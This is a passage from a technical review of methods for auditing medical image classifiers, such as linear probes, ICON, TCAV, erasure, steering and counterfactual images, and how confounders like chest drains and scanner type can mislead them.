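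In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues probed MedCLIP, whose image network is a ResNet-50. They froze the network and placed one probe after each of its 16 blocks and a seventeenth after the final pooling. They trained the whole set of probes three times, on NIH-CXR14 and on PadChest, a collection of about 160,000 X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. All the probes predicted diagnoses rather than signs.

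| Collection and diagnosis | Positive test images | AUC of final probe | AUC by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14, collapsed lung | 2,665 of 25,596 | 0.839 | Drain 0.840, no drain 0.812 |
| PadChest, enlarged heart | 1,866 of 21,770 | 0.905 | Imaging Dynamics scanner 0.917, Philips scanner 0.893 |
| PadChest, collapsed lung | 82 of 21,770 | 0.875 | Imaging Dynamics scanner 0.852, Philips scanner 0.801 |

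The NIH-CXR14 result is better evidence against confounding by drains than for it. The team grouped images with and without a collapsed lung by whether a drain was present. A probe that detected only drains would score 0.5 within each group, so the score of 0.812 among images without drains means that the probe detects something else. The small gap between the groups' scores is less informative, because a probe that detected only drains would show no gap. These conclusions depend on the drain labels, which are unreliable for images without a collapsed lung.

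The PadChest result for collapsed lungs is more suspicious because the overall AUC is higher than the AUC on either scanner. This can happen when a probe gains from comparing images across scanners. Philips machines took 78 of the 82 positive images but only about half of the negative ones, so a probe that recognized only the scanner would have an AUC of about 0.73. For enlarged hearts, where the positive images are split almost evenly between the scanners, the overall AUC lies between the AUCs for the two scanners, as expected without this kind of confounding. With so few collapsed lungs, chance could also explain why their overall AUC is higher than the AUC on either scanner.

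Pedersen and colleagues also checked calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% are positive. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated. All three final probes were badly calibrated to some degree. The probe for collapsed lungs on PadChest was the worst, and it had by far the fewest positive examples. Poor calibration doesn't identify a confounder, and the rarity of positive examples may explain much of it.

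The team then looked at which layers the probes became confident in, measuring confidence as the distance of a predicted probability from 0.5. Boland and colleagues had earlier experimented with artificial shortcuts and found that noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while a small red square affected it in later ones. Pedersen's team therefore expected drains to affect later layers, like the square, and scanner differences to affect early layers, like the noise.

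The curves were consistent with this. On NIH-CXR14, confidence about collapsed lungs stayed low until block 13, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a collapsed lung. It stayed below 0.25 for the other images, but was higher for those with a drain than for those without. On PadChest, it jumped at block 3.

This is weak evidence about what the probes detected. ResNet-50 doubles its channels at about these two points, so the probes also receive more inputs there. The probes for enlarged hearts became more confident at block 13 too, and the team did not interpret that as a shortcut. A network would probably also recognize a collapsed lung itself only in its later layers. Images from the Imaging Dynamics scanner have a letter "R" in the corner, and the team concluded that the curves could not distinguish a local mark from diffuse noise.

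### When the diagnosis is the confounder

The diagnosis itself can be a confounder. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues showed this in *ICON decomposition* (2026) with a VGG-16 network trained to classify skin lesions. They removed every photograph with the outline of a microscope lens from the data, so no lens outlines appeared in the network's training on skin lesions. For the audit, they inserted an artificial lens outline into some of the melanoma images.

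As they increased the share of melanomas with the outline, its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the outline in the last two layers also rose, to as much as 12% of the total score for all 18 artifacts and diagnoses. The network had not changed. Its activations separated melanomas from other lesions, and in the audit images, the lens outline label had become nearly identical to the melanoma label.

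Rane's team assumed that the outline had no effect on the last two layers, but didn't measure this. A network can respond to an object it has never seen, and the team did find the outline encoded in early layers. But changing how often the outline appears in the audit set can't improve a fixed network's representation of it, so the rise in the score must come mainly from the audit data.

A confounder can also make a missing clinical sign look present. Suppose a classifier recognizes collapsed lungs by some sign other than the pleural line. Most images with a pleural line show a collapsed lung and most others don't, so a probe can predict the line from whatever the classifier uses for the diagnosis. To rule this out, the developers need to compare images with the same diagnosis, such as collapsed lungs with and without a visible pleural line.

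Rane and colleagues measured this effect in simulated images, where they knew which features mattered. They drew small pictures made of colored shapes and defined 100 features, of which only 15 affected the pictures. Another 60 had no effect but correlated with one of those 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Across 90 convolutional networks, linear probes assigned irrelevant features 8 to 12 times as much importance at a correlation of 0.6 as at zero. With the team's own method, ICON, the ratio was 1.0 to 1.2.

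A probe can predict a clinical feature from the network's activations if the feature correlates with something else visible in the image. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that the network represents the feature itself.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

A linear probe tests one feature at a time. ICON analyzes all the labeled features and the diagnosis together, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each accounts for. *H* is a table of activations with one row per audit image, and *C* is a table with the same rows that holds the feature labels and the diagnosis. The method rescales every column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then proceeds as follows.

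1. **Find a matching pair.** Choose weights *u* for the activations and *v* for the labels, each of length one, so that the weighted sums *Hu* and *Cv* have the highest possible covariance. This is called partial least squares. It might pair a group of channels with a combination of "drain" and "pleural line."
2. **Subtract and repeat.** Remove from each table everything that its own weighted sum explains, and look for the next pair in what is left. Stop when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the original tables.
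3. **Measure each pair.** Calculate the share of the layer's variance that the labels explain through the pair:

   share = ‖γ‖² Var(*h*) R² / Var(*H*).

Here *h* is the pair's weighted sum of activations, γ is how strongly each activation varies with *h*, and R² is the fraction of *h*'s variance that the labels can predict. To divide the share among the labels, they are ranked by their squared weights in *v* and added to a regression for *h* one at a time. Each label gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the labels already added. Each label's credit is then summed over all the pairs, and these totals plus the unexplained part add up to 100% of the layer's variance.

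Step 4 keeps correlated features from receiving credit twice, but it also involves a choice that the data can't settle. Suppose that drains alone explain 50% of the variance of *h*, the pleural line alone explains 40%, and the two together explain 52%. Most of what either explains is shared with the other. Rane's team compared ICON with several established rules, which would divide these invented figures differently:

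| Rule | Credit to drain (%) | Credit to pleural line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature on its own | 50 | 40 |
| ICON, if the drain has the larger weight | 50 | 2 |
| Partial R² (only what the other feature can't explain) | 12 | 2 |
| Shapley R² (average over both orders) | 31 | 21 |

If the pleural line had the larger weight, ICON would assign 40% to the line and 12% to the drain. The team chose this rule to avoid false alarms when looking for shortcuts.

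The rule worked well in the simulation. The team measured error on a scale from 0, for exact agreement with the true importances, to 1. ICON's typical error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers tested, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing method in each. At the single output value, partial R² did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15. ICON's error leveled off with about 250 labeled images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it in the last hidden layer.

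A low ICON share is weaker evidence than a low probe score that a sign is missing. A pleural line correlates strongly with the diagnosis of collapsed lung, which ICON includes among its labels. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, ICON assigns the shared variance to it and may assign almost none to the line, even if the network represents the line well. ICON also measures how much of the layer's variation a feature accounts for, and a probe can easily detect a sign that accounts for very little of it.

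Like a linear probe, ICON assumes linear encoding, and it can account only for labeled features. The unexplained share can indicate that something is left out, but not whether it is an unlabeled feature or a nonlinear encoding of a labeled one. That share was about 80% or more in the hidden layers of the skin network. Rane's team ran all of these tests themselves, on simulation software they developed, so an evaluation by another group would be useful.

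### The probe's top feature in a brain-age model

The team also compared ICON and linear probes on a real problem with no known right answer. They trained a convolutional network to estimate age from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its average error was 2.9 years. Of 30 other features, the probes ranked employment status highest at the output. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and under 1% to the 30 features combined.

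A probe could easily predict employment status well even if the network doesn't use it. Retired people are generally older than employed people, so the probe can use any output that tracks age to predict who is retired.

Rane and colleagues used two tests to check eight features, the top five from each method. In one test, they chose a group of people in whom the feature did not correlate with age, and a control group with the same ages in whom it did. A network that used the feature as a proxy for age should make larger errors in the first group. The errors did not differ significantly for any of the six features they could test this way. They could not test employment status because some age groups lacked one of its categories. For example, the youngest group included no retired people.

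The other test checked whether the network's output still tracked a feature after accounting for age and the other seven features. Employment status, the probe's top feature, had no significant link to the output, with a P value of 0.15 in the least favorable of five runs. This was the only test available for that feature. The result doesn't support the idea that the network uses employment status, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

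This test found a significant link for three features, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. One of them, reaction time, was also among the probe's top five. Systolic blood pressure, which both methods had in their top five, narrowly missed significance, with a P value of 0.0065 against a threshold of 0.0063. The test's agreement with ICON is less impressive because both adjust for age and other features, so they are likely to favor the same ones.

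### Choosing a remedy

The most direct remedy is to stratify, scoring the probe separately on images with and without the confounder. In the invented case, a probe that detects only drains scores 0.5 on images without drains. The developers should also train a new probe on drain-free images. A probe trained on all the images may rely mostly on the drain even if it could have used the pleural line, so its low score on drain-free images would not show that the classifier misses the line.

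Stratifying uses up positive examples quickly. Suppose an audit has 600 test images, 60 of them with a pleural line, and the drain frequencies are the same as before. For an expected AUC of 0.70, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives these intervals:

| Test images used | With the line | Without the line | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 60 | 540 | ±0.08 |
| Drain-free images only | 12 | 513 | ±0.17 |
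| Matched for drains | 60 | 34 | ±0.11 |

The last row shows matching, in which the developers select images so that drains are equally common with and without the line. Only 27 images without the line have a drain, so the matched set includes all 27, plus seven images with neither the line nor a drain. A probe that detects only drains again scores 0.5. The interval is narrower than for drain-free images, but 80% of the positive images come from patients with drains. If the developers mainly want to know about untreated patients, they should collect more drain-free cases instead.

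Matching works for whole classifiers too. Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, and it reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its accuracy above chance had depended on that correlation. Matching fails when some combinations never occur, as with employment status in the youngest age groups.

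A third remedy is to remove the confounder from the activations. The developers train a probe for drains, take its direction *w*, scaled to length one, and replace each set of activations *z* with

*z*′ = *z* − (*w*·*z*)*w*.

They then train the probe for the pleural line on *z*′. This needs no extra images, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can damage the feature of interest. The damage can occur because a probe for the confounder also tends to put weight on whatever correlates with the confounder. They showed that this can happen even when the confounder has its own activations that predict it perfectly, since using the correlated activations as well can widen the gap between the two classes.

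Subtracting the drain probe's direction can make a pleural line that is present look weak. Suppose one activation is 1 when a pleural line is present and another is 1 when a drain is present. Because the two often occur together, the drain probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The subtraction then leaves only 0.8 × line − 0.6 × drain. This is 0.8 for an image with only a line, 0.2 for an image with both, and 0 for an image with neither, so in noisy data a collapsed lung treated with a drain would be hard to tell from a normal lung.

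Some methods repeat the subtraction with new probes until no linear probe can detect the confounder, but this can remove more of the useful information too. In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that this loss grew as the confounder's correlation with the main label increased, until the classifiers were only guessing. Repeated subtraction is therefore least reliable for confounders that correlate strongly with a sign, which are the ones developers most need to deal with.

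*Probing the Probes* tried a related subtraction, removing the direction of the probe trained on mistakes from that of the ordinary probe. Computer-generated images of what the car probe responded to then showed less road and vegetation. The paper does not report whether accuracy improved, and it notes that training on more of the difficult negative images might work better. For the pleural line, those would be X-rays with a drain but no pleural line.

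Joint methods such as ICON are most useful for deciding which confounders to stratify by. With a few hundred images, they can analyze dozens of labeled features at once, whereas stratifying by more than two or three would leave almost no positive examples in each group. When two features nearly always occur together, however, how a joint method divides credit between them depends on its attribution rule, and determining which one the network represents requires images in which they occur separately.

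All of these methods need labels for the confounder. To find one that nobody has labeled, the developers can look at the probe's mistakes, as the researchers did with the photographs their probe mistook for horses. A radiologist reviews the images without the sign that the probe scores highest. If many of them show a drain, a pacemaker or lettering from the same scanner, the developers can label the whole audit set for it and score the probe again, separately on the images with and without it.

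## Does the classifier use the features that a probe can read?

A classifier can represent a clinical sign well without using it to make the diagnosis. Probe scores can't show this, because the probe learns its own weights for the activations, which may be quite different from the output layer's. For example, a probe might detect the pleural line with an AUC of 0.95 in a network whose score for collapsed lung is the same with or without the line.

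A sign is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The output is sensitive to the sign if the disease score changes when the activations shift in the way the sign shifts them. The diagnosis depends on the sign if some patients would receive a different diagnosis without it.

Suppose one penultimate activation is 1 when there is a pleural line and another is 1 when there is a chest drain. The output layer computes

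score = *k* × line + 3 × drain − 1,

and the classifier reports a collapsed lung if the score is above 0. An untreated patient has a line but no drain.

| Weight *k* | Probe AUC for the line | Untreated patient's score | Collapsed lung reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | No |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | No |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |

With a weight of 0, a probe can read the line, but the line has no effect on the output. With a weight of 0.2, the line changes the output but not any patient's diagnosis. With a weight of 1.5, the diagnosis depends on the line for untreated patients but not for treated ones, because their drain alone gives a score of 2. The networks with weights of 0 and 0.2 miss every untreated patient despite a perfect probe score.

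### Features that the task did not need

The clearest evidence that networks hold information they don't need comes from language models. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which a property had the same value in every training example. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For one version, the team trained networks on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help classify the pairs. The team trained comparison networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both sets of networks for tense. They did the same for whether the subject was singular and for whether the object was singular.

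The table gives probe accuracy for one of their four network designs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Trained on mixed data (%) | Trained with the property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In all four designs, holding a property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. The probes were small neural networks, not linear models, but they could not succeed by memorizing words because the key words in the test sentences were not in the probes' training data.

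Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with, which had been learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design with random initial representations instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Many medical classifiers start from weights learned on everyday photographs, so they may also contain features that aren't needed for diagnosis. A high probe score for such a feature is not evidence that the classifier uses it for diagnosis.

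### The derivative along the probe's direction

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), measures sensitivity. The developers take the concept activation vector *v* for a sign and calculate how fast the disease score *f* changes as an image's activations *h* move along it:

S = lim(ε→0) [*f*(*h* + ε*v*) − *f*(*h*)] / ε = ∇*f*(*h*)·*v*.

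∇*f*(*h*) gives the rate at which the classifier's score rises with each activation. If S is positive, slightly more of the clinical sign would raise the image's score. The TCAV score is the share of disease images that have a positive S.

Even a meaningless direction has a TCAV score, so the developers need a baseline. They train the sign's probe many times, each time with different negative images, and train other probes to separate two random sets of images. The sign counts as influential only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from those of the random directions.

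The comparison is essential at the penultimate layer. The disease score there is *a*·*h* + *b*, where *a* holds the output layer's weights, so S equals *a*·*v* for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A random direction scores 1 about half the time, so a single score of 1 is not evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the feature, although a consistent score of 1 over many repeated probes would be.

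TCAV counts how often a sign raises the classifier's score but not by how much. In the invented network, weights of 0.2 and 1.5 both give a TCAV score of 1, but the network detects untreated patients only with the weight of 1.5. A sign that strongly raises the classifier's score in half the images and lowers it in the other half gets a TCAV score of 0.5, which looks like no influence.

The probe's direction may also be wrong. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that a linear classifier finds the direction that best separates two groups, and that other variation in the data can pull this direction away from the one in which the feature changes the activations. Suppose that one activation equals the sign (1 if present, 0 if absent) plus the image's brightness, and another equals brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which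 cancels the brightness. If the output layer adds the two activations, the derivative along the probe's direction is 1 − 1 = 0, so TCAV would measure no sensitivity to the sign even though the sign raises the score by 1.

A simple alternative is to take the average activations of images with the sign and subtract the average activations of images without it. In this example, the difference gives the correct direction if average brightness is the same in both groups. But if one group has more drains, the difference will also include the effect of drains.

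### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

Developers can also test whether a classifier uses a feature such as asymmetry by comparing its scores, without looking at its activations. As with probes, they need to compare lesions with the same diagnosis, since melanomas are more often asymmetrical than moles. If the classifier gives asymmetrical melanomas higher scores than symmetrical ones, its output varies with asymmetry in a way that the diagnosis can't explain.

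This test of conditional dependence checks whether the sign *X* and the classifier's output *Ŷ* are still related once the true diagnosis *Y* is fixed. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues applied it to convolutional skin-lesion classifiers in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. The ABCD rule helps dermatologists tell melanomas from moles by asymmetry, border, color and dermoscopic structures, which are patterns visible through a skin microscope.

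The team tested nine versions of a melanoma classifier and six versions of a seborrheic keratosis classifier, built on three network designs. They also tested the eight outputs of an ensemble of five other networks, one output for each lesion type. They ran three statistical tests for each criterion and counted the criterion as used if at least two were significant at the 1% level.

| Criterion | What the software measured | Melanoma versions using it (of 9) | Keratosis versions using it (of 6) | Ensemble outputs using it (of 8) |
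|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Number of perpendicular axes of symmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | Roundness of the outline | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Color | How many of six colors appear | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | How many of five kinds appear | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The counts for dermoscopic structures come from the individual test results. The paper's text gives one melanoma version and four keratosis versions instead.

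The results for asymmetry and border make sense, because the ABCD rule is meant for melanoma, not keratosis. They also depend on how the software measured each criterion. Dermatologists judge how abruptly the pigment ends at the border, while the software calculated 4π × area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and lower for a ragged outline. The melanoma scores therefore varied with the lesion's shape, which is not quite what dermatologists judge when they apply the border criterion.

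Color is the best candidate here for a clinical sign that melanoma classifiers neglect. Only three versions used it, all of them DenseNet-161, and none of the Inception v4 or ResNet-152 versions did. Lucieri and colleagues' probes for three or more colors passed their low cutoff on the RECOD network, also an Inception v4, so networks of this kind may represent color without using it. But the probes and the dependence test used different networks, and the test measured color crudely, counting a color as present even if it appeared in only one pixel.

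For dermoscopic structures, a test that can detect nonlinear relationships was positive for 20 of the 23 outputs, and the linear test for only four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that a lesion with many structures is harder to classify but no more likely to be put in any particular class. A sign can therefore affect a classifier's scores without counting as evidence for the disease.

To check for false alarms, the team tested four features that should be almost useless, such as the lesion's orientation in the photograph and the image's position in the archive. The method counted them as used in only 2 of 92 cases. According to the method, 22 of the 23 outputs varied with the size of colorful patches stuck beside the lesion, which appear only in images of benign lesions, and 20 varied with the patient's age.

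The result for age shows the method's main limit, which is that a positive result may come from a correlated feature. A photograph doesn't show a patient's age directly, only things that go with it, such as body hair. Similarly, the test might be positive for the pleural line because larger collapses have both clearer lines and darker lungs, even if the classifier responds only to the darkness. Reimers and colleagues treat the image as the feature of interest plus everything independent of it, but acknowledge that real features overlap. Adjusting for other labeled features, as in the follow-up to ICON's brain-age results, reduces this problem.

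A statistically significant effect may also be too small to change any diagnosis. With the roughly 10,000 images available for most features, even a very small effect can be significant. A negative result is inconclusive too, because the method can miss effects that change individual patients' scores without changing the overall distribution.

### Erasing a direction

A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the diagnosis changes. The developers can erase a sign's direction *w* from an image's activations *z*, using the same subtraction that removes a confounder, and pass the result to the rest of the network. At the penultimate layer, this changes the disease score by

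−(*w*·*z*)(*a*·*w*).

Here *w*·*z* is how strongly the image expresses the direction, and *a*·*w* is how much weight the output layer gives it. TCAV uses only the sign of *a*·*w*. Erasure also uses the sizes of both terms, so developers can count how many patients' diagnoses it changes.

Pahde's team used erasure to remove shortcuts they had planted. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some melanoma photographs, a timestamp to some images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to some X-rays of enlarged hearts. They trained networks on these images. To measure how much the networks relied on the shortcuts, the team added the same artifacts to test images from every class, and accuracy fell sharply.

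They then erased the artifact's direction either from every image or only from images in which the direction indicated that the artifact was present. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50.

| Planted artifact | Clean images, erased from all | Clean images, erased only where detected | Artifact in every class, erased only where detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Timestamp | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
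| Brightness | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The clean images contained no planted artifact, so a perfect erasure would have left the network's accuracy on them unchanged. Erasing from every image gave accuracies 5 to 14 points lower than erasing selectively, which suggests that it also removed information the network needed for the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage" to features entangled with the one being erased. When erasure is used to test whether a classifier relies on a sign, this damage can make a sign the classifier ignores look important. If the direction for the pleural line partly overlaps with the direction for drains, erasing the pleural line direction will change the scores of a classifier that relies only on drains.

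Erasure can also remove too little. Even after selective erasure, accuracy on skin lesions was 0.87 for clean images but 0.60 when circles appeared in every class, so the circles still caused errors. The team may have failed to detect some circles, or the direction may have captured only part of what the network had learned about them. Pahde and colleagues note that several units can represent the same feature, so erasing one direction may leave the feature represented elsewhere.

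In the brightness example, erasing the probe's direction turns both activations into brightness plus half the sign. Their sum doesn't change, so the disease score doesn't either, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use the sign.

Selective erasure is one reply to the first objection because it protects images that don't contain the erased sign, but it doesn't protect the other signs in images that contain it. The developers can also erase random directions of the same length, and train new probes to check whether the other signs are as readable as before. If they aren't, the developers can't attribute a change in the diagnosis to the erased sign alone.

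To answer the second objection, the developers can train a new probe for the sign after erasing it. If the new probe can still read the sign, an unchanged diagnosis is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. The developers could erase the new probe's direction too and repeat, but this does not fully answer the objection for a sign that nearly always appears with another one, because of the damage that Kumar and colleagues found.

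Pahde's team also tried fine-tuning the network with a penalty on the derivative along the artifact's direction. Accuracy on clean images was 0.86, 0.97 and 0.82 for the three tasks, so fine-tuning reduced accuracy less than erasing the direction from every image. Because fine-tuning changes the network, it can correct reliance on a shortcut but can't show which features the original network used.

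### Shifting a direction in Harrison.Rad 1.5

Developers can also add a direction instead of erasing it, which is called steering. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest tests of this kind on X-rays. It is Harrison.ai's report on its own product. Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a language model connected to an image encoder, and the company has not disclosed the details of its architecture. The steering took place in the language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

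Mall and colleagues found directions for 17 chest X-ray findings, mainly by subtracting average activations. On held-out data, the directions had a mean AUC of 0.873, ranging from 0.776 for fluid around the lung to 0.999 for scoliosis. They recognized that this did not show that the model used the findings, so they took cases without a given finding, added or subtracted its direction, and measured the change in the model's score for the first part of the finding's name. At a strength of 1, the shift was as long as the average activation vector.

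| Finding | AUC | Change at −1 | Change at +1 | Change at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | 0.843 | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.797 | −3.65 | −0.60 | −2.64 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.776 | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 |

For eight of the 17 findings, including pacemakers and enlarged hearts, adding the direction raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. Pneumonia followed the same pattern except at the largest shift. For the other eight, the score fell whether the team added or subtracted the direction.

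Mall and colleagues call these last eight directions, along with pneumonia, "subtractive" and describe them as dependable for suppressing a finding. That seems too generous. When moving either way along a direction lowers the score, the likely reason is that any large disturbance lowers it, and a shift as long as the activations themselves is large. Mall and colleagues could have tested this with shifts of the same length in random directions, but they report no such comparison. It would also strengthen the case for the eight findings that responded in both directions.

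The AUC did not reliably predict which findings would respond. Among the chest findings, the eight that responded as expected had a mean AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the other nine. The pattern was reversed among the 24 bone and joint findings tested, with a mean AUC of 0.87 for the 11 that responded and 0.92 for the 13 that didn't. The direction for a loose fragment in a joint had an AUC of 0.999, but the score fell by 3.7 to 3.9 at all three strengths. Even near-perfect decodability therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction controls the output, though this result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use loose fragments, because smaller shifts might have worked.

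Some of the directions also overlapped. The breathing-tube and central venous catheter directions had a cosine similarity of 0.75, and the two devices often appear in the same intensive-care patients. Adding one unit of the breathing-tube direction therefore also moves the activations 0.75 units along the catheter direction, so a change in the score for one device may partly reflect the other device.

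### Changing the image

Developers can avoid the problem of finding the right direction by editing the image itself. A counterfactual image is a real image with small, realistic changes that lead the classifier to a different diagnosis. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues made such images for five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one as malignant. They designed the training so that the model would change only what affected the score.

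Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these pairs independently, without knowing which version the classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Unlike probing, this method doesn't require anyone to list the features in advance.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. Four of the five treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. ModelDerm, trained only on ordinary photographs, treated it as a sign of a benign lesion when tested on images taken through a skin microscope. It missed one melanoma partly for this reason. A probe for dark pigment could score well on ModelDerm without revealing that the classifier counted dark pigment as evidence against melanoma.

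The dermatologists also often noted a difference in the number of colors, and more colors usually went with a malignant score. This is some evidence that skin-lesion classifiers don't generally neglect color, although Reimers and colleagues tested different networks. Atypical pigment networks, a recognized sign of melanoma, mattered for three of the classifiers on microscope images. Features of the background skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness, also affected the scores.

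The team checked one of these findings by shifting the color of 20,260 images with ordinary software. The classifier DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. The team could not check most of the other features this way, because no available tool could reliably add or remove a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else.

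Generated images can change several features at once. Malignant versions often had darker background skin, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, lighting or both. The dermatologists might also overlook a pattern that a network uses but a person wouldn't find meaningful. How often a feature changes doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on it, because that frequency also depends on how common the feature is and how easily the generative model can alter it.

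To test whether the classifier uses a specific sign, developers could edit the sign out of images and compare the classifier's response with a probe's. For example, a radiologist could paint out the pleural line in X-rays of untreated patients, and the developers could run the original and edited images through the frozen network. If the probe's score for the line falls while the classifier's score for a collapsed lung stays the same, the network represents the line but doesn't use it. They would also need to paint over a similar area elsewhere in each image to check that the probe isn't responding to the editing itself.

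## When a classifier misses a disease, where does the fault lie?

A classifier can miss a disease because of a feature fault or an output fault. In a feature fault, the activations for the missed patients look much like those for healthy ones. If the activations differ but the output layer doesn't turn that difference into a positive answer, the classifier has an output fault. Developers can often repair an output fault in the existing network, while a feature fault usually requires new images, new labels or sharper input.

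### Refitting the output layer

In a convolutional network with a linear output layer, training a linear probe for the diagnosis on the penultimate layer refits the output layer on the audit set. The output layer computes *a*·*z* + *b* from the pooled activations *z*, and the probe computes *w*·*z* + *c*. The software reports the disease if the output layer's score is above a threshold *t*. If the probe's weights *w* rank held-out patients much better than the original weights *a*, the activations contained information that the output layer weighted poorly.

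These invented figures show how the comparison separates the faults. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of diseased patients that the classifier detects.

| Classifier's AUC | Probe's AUC | Ceiling AUC | Recall | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 10% | Threshold |
| 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 35% | Output weights |
| 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 35% | Features |

If a classifier has a good AUC but poor recall, the fault is probably in the threshold, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow normal curves with the same spread, and the AUC is 0.85. The classifier detects 73% of the sick patients if its threshold allows a false alarm rate of 20%, but only 5% if it allows a rate of 0.1%. Lowering *t* has the same effect as raising *b*, so the developers can correct this by changing one number.

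The comparison can mislead in both directions. A probe trained on a few hundred images may do no better than an output layer trained on 100,000, even if better weights exist. Developers can reduce this problem by penalizing the distance between *w* and *a* instead of the size of *w*, so that the probe departs from the existing weights only where the audit images provide evidence for a change. A probe can also beat the output layer by relying on a confounder that is more common in the audit set than in the training data, so developers should repeat the comparison on images without drains.

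If the comparison points to a fault in the features, the developers still need probes for individual signs to find out which ones are missing. If it points to the output weights, a high probe score for a sign such as the pleural line suggests that the output layer may be underweighting that sign.

### Two models that found no collapsed lungs

Kale and Bajwa's audit, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, also allows this comparison, because the models use the last layer's activations to choose between "Yes" and "No." They generate their answers with transformers, so the results apply only indirectly to convolutional classifiers.

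The researchers wrote 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from NIH-CXR14. The questions covered seven findings, each with 432 positive and 432 negative images and the same mix of ages and sexes. They then repeated the test for collapsed lungs on SIIM-ACR, a collection of 12,047 chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. A fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost every question, so they left it out of most of the analysis.

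| Model | Recall, NIH-CXR14 | Recall, SIIM-ACR | AUC of the model's own answer, NIH-CXR14 | Probe AUC, NIH-CXR14 | Probe AUC, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 47% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu | 67% | 86% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT | 0% | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.716 |

Kale and Bajwa ranked the images by the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No" to get an AUC for each model's own answer. On images with a collapsed lung, the average share for "Yes" was 2.6% for Qwen and 25.3% for HuatuoGPT.

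Qwen found no collapsed lungs with any of four wordings of the question, and a version about ten times larger found 19 of 432. Both failing models missed even the 144 largest collapses in the SIIM-ACR sample. They could answer "yes" to other questions, since both correctly recognized the images as chest X-rays.

Kale and Bajwa also tried sharper images, but Qwen found none of 100 collapsed lungs at either 512 pixels across or the original 1,024. This is weak evidence that resolution doesn't matter, because a model whose threshold rejects everything will have zero recall at any resolution. Comparing the AUC of its answers at both sizes would show whether sharper images helped it rank patients.

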